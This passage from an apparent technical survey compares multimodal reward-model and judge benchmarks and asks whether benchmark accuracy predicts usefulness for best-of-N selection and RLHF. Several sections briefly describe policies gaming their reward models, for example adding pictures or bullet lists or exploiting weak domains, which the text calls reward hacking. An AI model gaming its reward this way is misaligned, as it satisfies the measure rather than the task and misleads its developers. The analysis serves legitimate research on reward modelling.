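This rule is less strict than it sounds, because the weakest judges keep some easy pairs in the benchmark. A judge that always picks the first answer gives each answer one vote when it sees the pair in both orders. With two such judges, the better answer can get at most 16 of 18 votes, or 88.9%, so the pair stays even if the other seven judges always pick it.

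In a check on about 400 pairs, the judges' consensus matched human preference more often on the pairs that the filter removed (88.3%) than on those it kept (73.5%). People disagreed with the consensus on 10.5% of the removed pairs, which may be mistakes that nearly all the judges share.

Three professional raters then compared the answers in each of the roughly 5,900 remaining pairs on a seven-point scale, without knowing which models had written them. Hu and colleagues dropped pairs whose ratings were more than four points apart, whose average was close to the middle of the scale, or whose majority vote was a tie, which left about half of the pairs.

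For the reasoning pairs, three raters checked answers one at a time. A chosen answer needed a correct result and reasoning that all three considered free of major errors. Rejected answers had either a wrong result or a correct result with reasoning that all three found seriously flawed. These pairs did not pass through the nine-judge filter.

### Scores on MMRB2

Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and each verdict counts separately. Random picking therefore scores 50%, not the 25% of JudgeBench.

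| Judge | Text to image | Editing | Interleaved | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 66.6% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% | 59.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.7% | 51.0% | 51.3% | 48.8% | 50.7% |

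Many researchers use GPT-4o to grade image models, so its low score matters beyond this benchmark. Older image reward models did no better on the text-to-image task. ImageReward scored 54.0% and PickScore 58.6%, perhaps because they were trained on images from much weaker generators. Training on human preferences can still help. EditReward, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 67.2% on single-image edits, compared with 57.8% for the original model.

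Judges did worse when both answers came from the same model, as they do in 57.4% of the pairs. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 70.4% of same-model image pairs and 79.7% of the others. For interleaved answers, GPT-5 scored 69.4% on same-model pairs and 82.1% on the others. Reasoning tasks showed no consistent difference. In best-of-N selection and RLHF, a reward model compares answers from a single policy, so the same-model scores are a better guide to its usefulness.

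Taking the majority of nine verdicts from each judge added about one point to the scores of the GPT and Gemini models tested and nothing to Qwen3-VL's. Most of the errors therefore come from stable preferences, which repeated votes cannot remove.

Later papers in 2026 mostly report the two image tasks. These scores come from Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*:

| Model | Text to image | Editing |
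|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| RubricRM, 9 billion parameters | 72.0% | 75.4% |

RubricRM is a pair of judges, one for each task. Each judge writes weighted criteria for the request, scores both images on every criterion and adds up the results. Its editing score is half a point above Gemini 3 Pro's, well within the standard error of about 1.4 points for 1,000 pairs.

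GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5 did in the original study, which again suggests that the instructions differed. The scores Kan and colleagues list for Gemini 3.1 Pro are identical to the original study's scores for Gemini 3 Pro. They may be copies, so they don't show whether the newer model judges better.

How a judge gives its verdict can matter more than which judge is used. Kan and colleagues report 64.4% for Qwen3.5-9B on the editing task. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists 51.4% for the same model, and only 30.9% when it scored each picture separately. That last result is far below chance, probably because many pictures received the same score and ties counted as errors.

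Small judges have also improved. *MJ1* (2026) reported the best result on MMRB2 in March 2026 for a judge that uses 3 billion parameters at a time. The judge describes the visual content before comparing the answers, and its training rewarded verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped.

### A preference for pictures

In 297 of the reasoning pairs, one answer is text only and the other also contains images. All the leading judges favored the answer with images. GPT-5 was right 88.2% of the time when the answer with images was better, but only 38.9% of the time when the text-only answer was better.

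The calculation that separated judgment from style on RM-Bench can here separate judgment from a preference for pictures. A value of 0 in the last column would mean no preference for pictures.

| Judge | Accuracy when the answer with images is better | Accuracy when the text-only answer is better | Judgment | Image preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.4% | 70.3% | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.6% | 52.9% | 0.47 | 0.39 |
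| GPT-5 | 88.2% | 38.9% | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 80.6% | 18.3% | −0.02 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.9% | 10.5% | −0.17 | 1.08 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro identify the better answer about equally well, but GPT-5 favors answers with images much more strongly. GPT-4o barely distinguishes better answers from worse ones on these pairs and mostly picks the answer with images.

These labels depend on whether the result and reasoning are correct, so a judge shouldn't prefer a wrong answer because it includes a picture. A useful diagram can still improve an explanation. A policy trained with a judge that has this bias could learn to add pictures instead of solving the problem. A benchmark that never mixed media within a pair would miss the bias.

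### The human score and the filtering judges

Hu and colleagues compare the judges with human accuracy of more than 90%. Excluding ties, the raters agreed on 95.6% of the final pairs for the three generation tasks. But the researchers had already removed pairs because the raters disagreed or had no clear preference. If, hypothetically, raters agreed on 60% of the discarded half, agreement over all the rated pairs would be about 78%.

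The nine-judge filter has the opposite effect because it removes pairs that are easy for judges. Together, the two filters raise human scores and lower judge scores compared with unfiltered pairs. A fairer human score would come from a fourth rater who judged the pairs before the human filter and had no part in setting the labels. The gap between human and judge scores is still informative, because Gemini 3 Pro gets about a quarter of the pairs wrong even though people find them clear.

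The filter may also have favored Gemini 3 Pro over GPT-5. GPT-5's judgments helped remove easy pairs, including many that it got right, whereas Gemini 3 Pro's were not used. The effect is probably small, since a pair was removed only when nearly all nine judges agreed, and Gemini 3 Pro would have judged most of those pairs correctly too. The filter may have contributed to Gemini 3 Pro's leads of 3.9, 1.1 and 2.0 points on the three filtered tasks, but it can't explain the 9.3-point lead on reasoning, where it was not used.

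### Choosing the best of eight

Hu and colleagues tested whether MMRB2 scores predict usefulness by having seven judges choose among eight answers to the same prompt. They used one outside test for each of the four tasks, with a stronger and a weaker model writing the answers. The judges compared answers in knockout rounds, and the researchers scored each winner with the test's own measure.

In a knockout tournament among eight answers, the best one must win three rounds. If each model judged every comparison as accurately as it does on MMRB2, Gemini 3 Pro would find the best answer 0.763³ = 44% of the time and GPT-4o 0.597³ = 21%, compared with 12.5% for random choice. Actual success rates should be higher because real pools also contain easier comparisons.

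With GPT-5 as the judge, the image model FLUX improved from 73% to 79% on its test, and GPT-4o from 32% to 45% on visual reasoning. Judges' MMRB2 scores correlated above 0.8 with the quality of the chosen answers for all four tasks and both models. The researchers did not use GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 as judges because outside tests often use them for grading. They also removed MMRB2 pairs that shared a source with the interleaved test.

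These precautions make the result more convincing than a correlation based on shared questions. But with seven judges, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.8 runs from about 0.1 to 0.97. The same judges appear in every test, so the eight correlations aren't independent evidence. The experiment also tested only selection and did not train any policy.

### Video, audio and 3D

Two benchmarks called Omni-RewardBench extend coverage beyond text and images. Jin, Yuan and colleagues built the earlier one (*Omni-Reward*, 2025), which has 3,725 pairs covering nine tasks. Each item includes a written criterion for judging the answers, and ties are allowed as labels. Three doctoral students wrote the criteria and labeled the pairs. The team discarded 23% of the items because the criteria were invalid and then 15% because the labels conflicted.

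The table shows accuracy when ties are allowed, so random choice among the three verdicts scores 33%.

| Task | Average | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Text to text | 67.3% | 78.2% |
| Text and image to text | 55.5% | 61.7% |
| Text and video to text | 63.0% | 69.3% |
| Text and audio to text | 59.7% | 62.8% |
| Text to image | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Text to video | 55.6% | 65.0% |
| Text to audio | 34.8% | 44.5% |
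| Text to 3D | 54.0% | 70.9% |
| Image editing | 48.6% | 69.9% |

Judging generated audio was the hardest task, with an average close to chance. Only six of the outside models could process sound, which distorts the overall ranking because a model that can't attempt the hardest tasks can end up with a higher average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the highest overall score, 66.5%, but this covers only the seven tasks without audio. GPT-4o averages 64.6% across all nine tasks and 67.8% on those seven.

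Coverage within the new media is limited, because all the generated audio comes from one model and all the 3D objects come from another. Judges see pictures of each 3D object from several angles, so the 3D part tests judgment of images more than of 3D data.

Jin and colleagues also trained their own reward model, which scored 76.3% on VL-RewardBench, the benchmark whose pairs came from small models' mistakes. Contamination may explain part of that score. The model's training data include 83,124 pairs from the RLAIF-V dataset, and *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* found that 326 VL-RewardBench pairs overlap with that dataset. Models trained on RLAIF-V scored 80% on those pairs, compared with 60% to 64% for other models, but did no better on the rest. Jin and colleagues' model scored 94.2% on hallucination and only 60.4% on reasoning.

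*Omni-RewardBench* (Chan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shares its name with a separate, earlier benchmark, whose items each combine text with at most one other medium. The 2026 benchmark tests reward models for systems that process text, sound and images together. Chan and colleagues labeled the items automatically, had people verify them, and tested more than 20 models.

They identify three common kinds of failure. Suppose a video shows a calm street while a siren sounds off screen, and the question is whether there is an emergency nearby. In a perception failure, the judge doesn't recognize the siren. In a dominance failure, it relies on the picture and ignores the sound. In a fusion failure, it notices both but doesn't combine them correctly.

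Benchmark scores correlated with downstream performance at 0.94 on data similar to the benchmark's and at 0.72 on different data. This suggests that the scores predict performance less well on kinds of material the benchmark doesn't contain.

*Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) shows that one medium can dominate training, even when the reward weights images and sound equally, if a judge credits that medium much more often. The judge scored a model's descriptions of images and of sound separately, and it awarded the visual score about three times as often as the audio score. Training then made the model rely more on images but no more on sound.

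Video can be difficult even without sound. *You Only Judge Once* reports that GPT-5 picked the best of four answers 87.1% of the time on an image benchmark and 50.1% of the time on a related video benchmark. The two benchmarks use different prompts and answers, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of video alone.

### More depth in image editing

*Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) introduces a reward model benchmark, EditReward-Compass, with 2,251 pairs for image editing alone. The pairs span 36 kinds of edit, including moving an object, predicting the result of a chemical reaction and marking the shortest path through a diagram.

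The benchmark's pairs are meant to resemble the same-model comparisons used in reinforcement learning. It samples varied edits from six models, adding randomness as a training run would. For edits that need knowledge or reasoning, it uses ten models because open models often failed at them. The benchmark therefore contains both same-model and different-model pairs.

Three experts selected candidate pairs, and five then checked every selected pair. A pair stayed only if all five agreed. If 70% of experts would prefer one edit and the five voted independently, they would all agree only 17% of the time, and 1.4% of those unanimous votes would favor the less popular edit. A majority vote of three experts would favor the less popular edit 22% of the time. Requiring unanimity makes the labels much more reliable but removes most of the close pairs.

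Kan and colleagues had three experts recheck GenAI-Bench, an older image benchmark, and kept only the pairs on which all three agreed with the original label. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 73.9% to 84.8%. The score of UnifiedReward-9B, a reward model, rose only from 69.2% to 72.8%, which put it behind an older model that it had previously beaten. Removing wrong labels explains part of the change, but the filtering also removed pairs that were merely disputed.

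EditReward-Compass is still difficult. The table gives some results for its three kinds of comparison.

| Model | Following the instruction | Keeping the rest unchanged | Visual quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.2% | 60.0% | 44.6% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.4% | 59.8% | 48.6% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning | 79.6% | 56.6% | 57.4% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.7% | 48.5% | 53.4% | 66.1% |
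| EditReward, scoring pictures separately | 55.2% | – | 63.7% | 56.0% |

The average obscures the weakest results because the categories differ in size. Judging from the published scores, about two thirds of the pairs test instructions and only about 7% test visual quality. If each category had equal weight, Gemini 3.1 Pro would average 62.6%.

EditReward has the best score for visual quality but is far behind on instructions. It returns scalar scores, which rarely tie. Some general judges score below 30% on parts of the benchmark, which suggests that those parts count ties as errors. Part of EditReward's lead may therefore come from its finer scale.

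The judge's instructions also matter. On pairs with a single source image, more detailed prompts raised the score of Qwen3-VL-8B by nearly 13 points.

A general editing score can hide a reward model's strengths that a narrower benchmark would show. In the comparison by Bai and colleagues, the reward model EditScore-72B scores 53.3% on MMRB2 editing, below GPT-4.1's 68.2%. On EditReward-Compass, however, EditScore-72B scores 62.6% at checking that the parts of a picture outside the edit stay unchanged, while GPT-4.1 scores 48.5%.

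Bai and colleagues' own model scores even higher on this measure, at 66.0%. But its training data includes cases from Edit-Compass, which supplied the instructions for EditReward-Compass, so some of its advantage may come from training on the same instructions.

### The price of breadth

The four benchmarks below divide their pairs very differently. The last column shows the standard error for a reward model with 70% accuracy on image editing, assuming the pairs are independent.

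| Benchmark | Media in the answers | Pairs | Editing pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench | text | 5,211 | 0 | – |
| MMRB2 | text and images | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1.4 points |
| Omni-RewardBench (2025) | text, images, video, audio, 3D | 3,725 | 229 | 3.0 points |
| EditReward-Compass | images | 2,251 | 2,251 | 1.0 point |

Multimodal RewardBench covers many subjects, from medicine to computer code, but doesn't test generated images. MMRB2 includes generated images and can detect when a reward model favors one medium, but it has no video, audio or dedicated safety pairs. The 2025 Omni-RewardBench can show that a reward model fails on a whole medium, but it has too few pairs to distinguish between good image-editing judges. EditReward-Compass distinguishes between those judges well but tests only image editing. Its results for each kind of edit are also limited,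 because its 36 kinds average only 63 pairs each.

Giving all nine Omni-RewardBench tasks the depth of MMRB2 would be expensive but possible. MMRB2 used about 5,900 ratings for each generation task, so nine tasks would need about 53,000. At MMRB2's pay rate of $85 an hour and an assumed five minutes per rating, the raters would cost about $376,000. Designers would also need several good audio and 3D generators, so that the benchmark did not mainly test familiarity with one generator's mistakes.

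## Whether scores predict usefulness in selection and training

A benchmark score can support three claims about a reward model: that it ranks the benchmark's items well, that it picks good answers in best-of-N selection, and that it trains a good policy. The first claim requires only correct labels and enough items. The other two are predictions, which researchers can test only by using reward models with known scores for selection and training, then measuring the quality of the resulting answers.

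Testing reward models on selection takes little compute, because the policy generates its answers once and every reward model can score the same set. Training needs a separate run for each reward model, so most training studies compare fewer than twenty. These studies provide less evidence than selection studies do, and that evidence gives less support to the idea that benchmark scores predict usefulness.

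### Best-of-16 and PPO with RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues ran both tests for *RewardBench 2*. For selection, the policy Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard benchmarks covering mathematics, code, general reasoning, factual questions, precise instructions and chat. Each of 113 reward models picked its highest-scoring answer to every prompt, and the researchers graded the chosen answers.

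The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with their average results on the seven tests. The 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.91 assumes that the models are independent, but many share base models or training data. The models also range from poor to excellent, so the correlation is good evidence that a model scoring 75% will select better answers than one scoring 55%, but not that a lead of one or two points matters.

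Of the domains, Factuality best predicted the overall result, and Math predicted results on the mathematics and code tests well. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, perhaps because none of the seven tests measures those skills. MMRB2 scores also predicted how well judges selected images and mixed answers, though this result comes from only seven judges.

For training, the researchers ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from the same Tulu policy. That policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained on similar preference data without a separate reward model reached 60.3. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but the policies' averages leveled off at about 60 for reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark.

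Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than this, often failing to improve the policy at all. They were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat version of the base model behind the Tulu policy, so it differs from the policy only in the training that followed the base model. Results also dropped when a reward model had learned from prompts unlike those used in PPO. Weakening the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point did not close the gap.

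All 17 reward models used the same tokenizer as the policy, so the experiment did not cover reward models from a different model family. Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from several settings for each reward model, which can hide a policy that improves at first and then collapses. Other benchmarks also predicted selection well and PPO poorly. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's data and settings to a model of the policy's own lineage, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

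### PPE and votes from users

Frick, Li and colleagues built PPE to predict the results of training (*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, 2024). Its human preference set contains 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. More than 6,000 people made the comparisons, using prompts in over 121 languages. The correctness set takes 2,555 prompts from five tests with checkable answers and adds 32 answers to each, all written by the same model.

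To find out which measures predict usefulness, Frick and colleagues trained nine policies, each with a different reward model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer that the reward model scored highest became the chosen answer, and a random lower-ranked one became the rejected answer. They trained each policy on its pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes comparing the trained policies with one another and with untrained models.

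| Reward model | Average accuracy on correctness pairs | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| none (the starting policy) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
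| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

The Arena scores are uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the last four policies may be no worse than the starting one, but they are clearly not much better. The largest reward model came last. The best policy leads the starting one by 38 points, equivalent to winning about 55% of comparisons.

Accuracy on the human preference set predicted the outcome best, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the outcome. Frick and colleagues had picked the nine models partly for their high RewardBench scores, so the scores covered a narrow range, which makes correlations unstable. But a negative correlation is still a poor result for a benchmark that developers were using to choose among these models.

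With only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared a dozen measures across a dozen kinds of prompt, and the best result among so many is probably partly due to luck. The correlation between the correctness accuracies in the table and the Arena scores is about 0.6, but it falls to 0.3 without Athene-RM-70B.

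The human preference set also matched its use more closely than most benchmarks will, because its prompts, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. Some of the researchers had helped build the Athene models, which finished first and second.

When Frick and colleagues scored each reward model by its worst category of prompts instead of its average, the correlation rose to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any domain in which its reward model is weak. The rise is too small to prove this with nine models, but the correlation rose similarly for nearly all their measures.

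DPO is closer to selection than PPO is, because the reward model ranks a fixed set of answers once, before training starts, and never has to score the new kinds of answer that the policy learns to write. Even selection can go wrong when the pool is large. On a set of Python problems, many reward models picked worse answers as the pool grew toward 32, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the reward model overrates.

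### Reward models with known errors

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, had warned in the same month that similar accuracy can lead to quite different policies. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. They then treated one model's scores as the truth and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, and repeated this for all ten, which gave 90 combinations. Because the "true" scores were known, they could calculate how much of the possible improvement each substitute achieved:

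share of the gain = ( J(π) − J(π₀) ) / ( J(π*) − J(π₀) )

J is the average true score of a policy's answers, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimized with the substitute, and π* is the policy optimized with the true scores. If optimizing with the true scores raises the average from 2 to 6 and optimizing with the substitute raises it only to 5, the substitute achieves 3 points of the 4-point gain, a share of 75%.

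Accuracy on the first RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Both correlations would probably be lower for published reward models. The ten models differed mainly in how much random noise their training labels contained, whereas published models also have systematic biases. Wen and colleagues also used the same prompts to measure accuracy and to optimize the policy.

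If a reward model's errors were pure noise, accuracy would tell a developer what to expect. Assume that the true scores and the errors both follow bell curves and are unrelated. The equations that Wen and colleagues give then reduce to

d = sin²( 180° · (a − 0.5) )

where a is the accuracy on random pairs and d is the true improvement to expect for each point gained in the reward model's score. With an accuracy of 90%, d is 0.90. With 75% it is 0.50, and with 60% it is only 0.10, so nine tenths of the apparent improvement is an illusion.

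The experiments did not follow this curve closely. When one model served as the truth, true scores hardly declined as the selection pressure increased. When another did, they fell noticeably for nearly all the substitutes, including some with similar accuracy. The kind of errors a reward model makes must therefore matter as well as the number.

### Accurate reward models that train slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on the gaps between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than a very inaccurate one. In this invented example, a policy has three possible answers to a prompt, listed from best to worst:

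| Answer | How often the policy writes it | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct but confusing | 50% | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Gibberish | almost never | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Model B orders all three pairs correctly. Model A orders two correctly but ranks gibberish above the confusing answer, so its accuracy is 67%.

In the simplest version of policy training, each answer has its own adjustable weight, and a small training step changes that weight in proportion to

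push(y) = π(y) · ( r(y) − V )

where π(y) is the probability of answer y, r(y) is its score and V is the average score of the policy's answers. With model A, V is 0.50 and the push toward the clear answer is 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25. With model B, V is 0.99 and the push is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The less accurate model starts out training the policy 50 times as fast. Its mistake about gibberish has practically no effect, because the policy almost never writes any.

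Rescaling model B's scores to a common range would not help, because they already run from 0 to 1, and nearly all of that range separates gibberish from everything else. This would not be a disadvantage in best-of-N, where a gap of 0.02 is enough to pick the clear answer. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

They measure the separation between a policy's answers by the reward variance:

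variance = Σ π(y) · ( r(y) − V )²

The variance of the reward is 0.25 for model A and 0.0001 for model B. The time needed to improve the policy by a given amount has a lower limit proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so the limit rises tenfold if the variance falls to a thousandth of its value. The variance also depends on which answers the policy tends to write. One reward model can therefore be better for one policy and worse for another, in which case no single leaderboard can rank reward models correctly for every policy.

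To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a small policy, Pythia 2.8B, on prompts from the public dataset UltraFeedback. They treated an existing reward model's scores as the true scores. Five of the six reward models they tested were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers. The sixth used the true scores, but with smaller gaps between them and the order unchanged. The table shows four of the six.

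| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned only from the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned only from other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the true improvement across the six models, while accuracy on other models' answers correlated at −0.51. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The deliberately flattened model partly explains the negative correlation, and Razin and colleagues note that accuracy does not always correlate negatively. Accuracy matters more in longer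 runs, because a policy trained with imperfect scores stops improving sooner and may get worse.

The reward model in the third row of the table is the most worrying for benchmark designers. Of the five trained models, it was the most accurate on other models' answers and the least accurate on the policy's own. Public benchmarks consist of other models' answers, so they would have ranked it first. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern of accuracy trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

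### Harmless and helpful errors

The gibberish in the example shows that some ranking errors do not affect training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort errors by their effect on the policy:

- **Harmful:** a bad answer gets the highest score, which leads to reward hacking, or it gets a middling score and is so common that the policy gets stuck on it.
- **Harmless:** the policy hardly ever writes the answer, or the wrong score is below the average for the policy's answers, so that training makes the answer rarer anyway.
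- **Helpful:** a mediocre answer gets a low score, which keeps the policy from settling for it.

The formula for the push shows how an error can help. In one simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best answer has a true score of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. Suppose the policy writes the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time. The average score is −0.62, the push toward the mediocre answer is 0.28, and the push toward the best is only 0.016. The policy comes to write mostly the mediocre answer, and progress nearly stops. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average is −0.98, the push toward the best answer rises to 0.020, and the mediocre answer becomes slightly less likely. They prove that if the best answer is rare enough at the start, correct scores can delay the policy arbitrarily long.

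They found a similar effect in a real language model. Each prompt set two constraints. One reward gave the policy half a point for each constraint it met, and the other gave a full point only if it met both. When one constraint was much easier than the other, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only the easy one.

An ordinary benchmark counts all these errors equally, so Shang and colleagues devised harm-aware accuracy, which counts an item as correct if every rejected answer scores below the chosen answer or below the average for the policy's own answers. For example, if the chosen answer scores 0.3, the rejected answer scores 0.4, and the policy's average is 0.6, the item is an error under ordinary accuracy. It is correct under harm-aware accuracy because training would discourage both answers.

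They compared the two measures using four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They trained each policy with 13 reward models chosen to span a wide range of *RewardBench 2* scores, and used another reward model to provide the true scores. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy. But the rank correlations for all versions of accuracy were below 0.4, and some were negative.

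Those figures use accuracy on the training prompts, which should predict the result best. Shang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured accuracy on *RewardBench 2*. With only 13 reward models, an observed correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.2 to 0.8, so a moderate link remains possible. Still, a developer who chose among these 13 by benchmark score could not have relied on getting one of the better ones.

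### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Judges can also fail in a way that accuracy doesn't detect. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used two judges with nearly equal benchmark scores to train Qwen3-8B in separate runs. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy improved on outside tests of science, code, instruction following and chat only when Qwen3-14B was the judge. When RRM-32B was the judge, its results on these tests collapsed.

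| Benchmark | Accuracy: Qwen3-14B | Accuracy: RRM-32B | Wrong reasons: Qwen3-14B | Wrong reasons: RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench 2*, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| PPE, human preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The last two columns show what Lai and colleagues call spurious correctness, the share of a judge's correct verdicts that rest on unsound reasons. In their example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. The judge correctly picks a sympathetic answer over a clinical one, but its stated reason is that the sympathetic answer's bulleted list is easier to read. A policy trained with this judge could learn to write more lists without becoming more sympathetic.

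Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for every label, then checked whether the judge's explanation contained the same decisive points. The fidelity score is the share of all items with both a correct verdict and matching reasons. On *RewardBench 2*, the score is 70.2% for Qwen3-14B and 56.0% for RRM-32B.

Lai and colleagues report that across the judges they used for training, accuracy correlated with the policies' results at 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark, and the fidelity score at 0.92 to 0.96. They used only seven judges, and one of them, RRM-32B, strongly influences the result. Without it, the published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Accuracy predicted the results fairly well for the other six judges but did not predict that RRM-32B would fail badly.

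RRM-32B's reasoning may not explain its failure. The policy and the other six judges all come from the Qwen3 series, so a difference in lineage could also have contributed, as it did in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and graded against them, which favors judges that reason as it does.

The same paper reports a more controlled comparison of two judges trained from Qwen3-8B on the same data. One was rewarded for correct verdicts alone, and the other for correct verdicts with matching reasons. Their accuracy on HelpSteer3 was almost identical, at 72.9% and 73.1%, but the policy trained with the first judge averaged 57.6 and the policy trained with the second averaged 59.7. With judges built on Qwen3-14B, the policies averaged 59.4 and 61.7.

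### A positive link in robotics

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) found that more accurate reward models do train better robots. Their reward models watch a video of a robot attempting a task and rate its progress from 1 to 5. They measure quality by the mean absolute error:

MAE = (1/N) · Σ | r̂ᵢ − rᵢ |

where N is the number of videos, r̂ᵢ is the predicted rating and rᵢ is the correct one. In simulation, they saved one reward model at several stages of its own training, measured the error of each version on new episodes of the same three tasks, and trained robot policies with each. Lower error went with more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

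In a test with a real robot arm, the reward model with the better benchmark score was also more useful for training. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.67 on the researchers' benchmark, compared with 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The arm's success rate at moving a toy monkey rose from 5% to 50% after training with RoboReward 8B, to 10% with the Gemini model, and to 75% with rewards from a person. At opening a drawer, it rose from 10% to 80%, 45% and 90%, respectively. Each rate comes from only 20 attempts, and two reward models can't establish a general relationship, but most of these differences are large.

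The next table compares the training studies. The figures from Wen and colleagues and from Shang and colleagues are rank correlations.

| Study | How the reward models differed | What the score measured | Correlation with the training result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | mostly stages in the training of one model | error on new episodes of the same tasks | 0.83 |
| Frick and colleagues | nine published models | accuracy on votes from the site that also judged the policies | 0.77 |
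| Wen and colleagues | share of reversed training labels | accuracy on the prompts used for PPO | 0.61 |
| Lai and colleagues | seven judges, some trained for the study | accuracy on *RewardBench 2* pairs | 0.38 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 published models | accuracy on the training prompts | below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| Razin and colleagues | source of the training answers, plus one flattened model | accuracy on other models' answers | −0.51 |

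The robot study differs from most of the others in at least three ways. First, its reward models range from untrained to fully trained, and *RewardBench 2* also separated poor reward models from decent ones in PPO. Second, its reward models are successive versions of one model, so they probably share most of their biases and differ mainly in how often they are wrong. Third, its test episodes showed the same tasks that the policies were learning.

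Absolute error may also be a better measure than accuracy because it penalizes a reward model that bunches its scores together, which accuracy ignores. In the earlier example, if the confusing answer deserved a score of 0.20, model B's score of 0.98 would count as a large error even though the order was right. In the robot simulations, policies also trained much faster with learned progress ratings than with learned judgments of success or failure.

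Absolute error is hard to measure for chatbots. A simulator can measure how far a robot travelled, but people often rate the same explanation or poem differently, and scalar reward models have no fixed scale. The spread of scores across a policy's answers is much easier to measure.

### Coverage, difficulty or the policy's own answers

For best-of-N with a moderate number of answers, developers have good reason to choose a reward model by its score on a broad benchmark if the gap in scores is large and the benchmark includes their kind of task. For training, a low score is a reason to reject a reward model, but to choose among the rest, developers need trial runs with the policy they intend to train.

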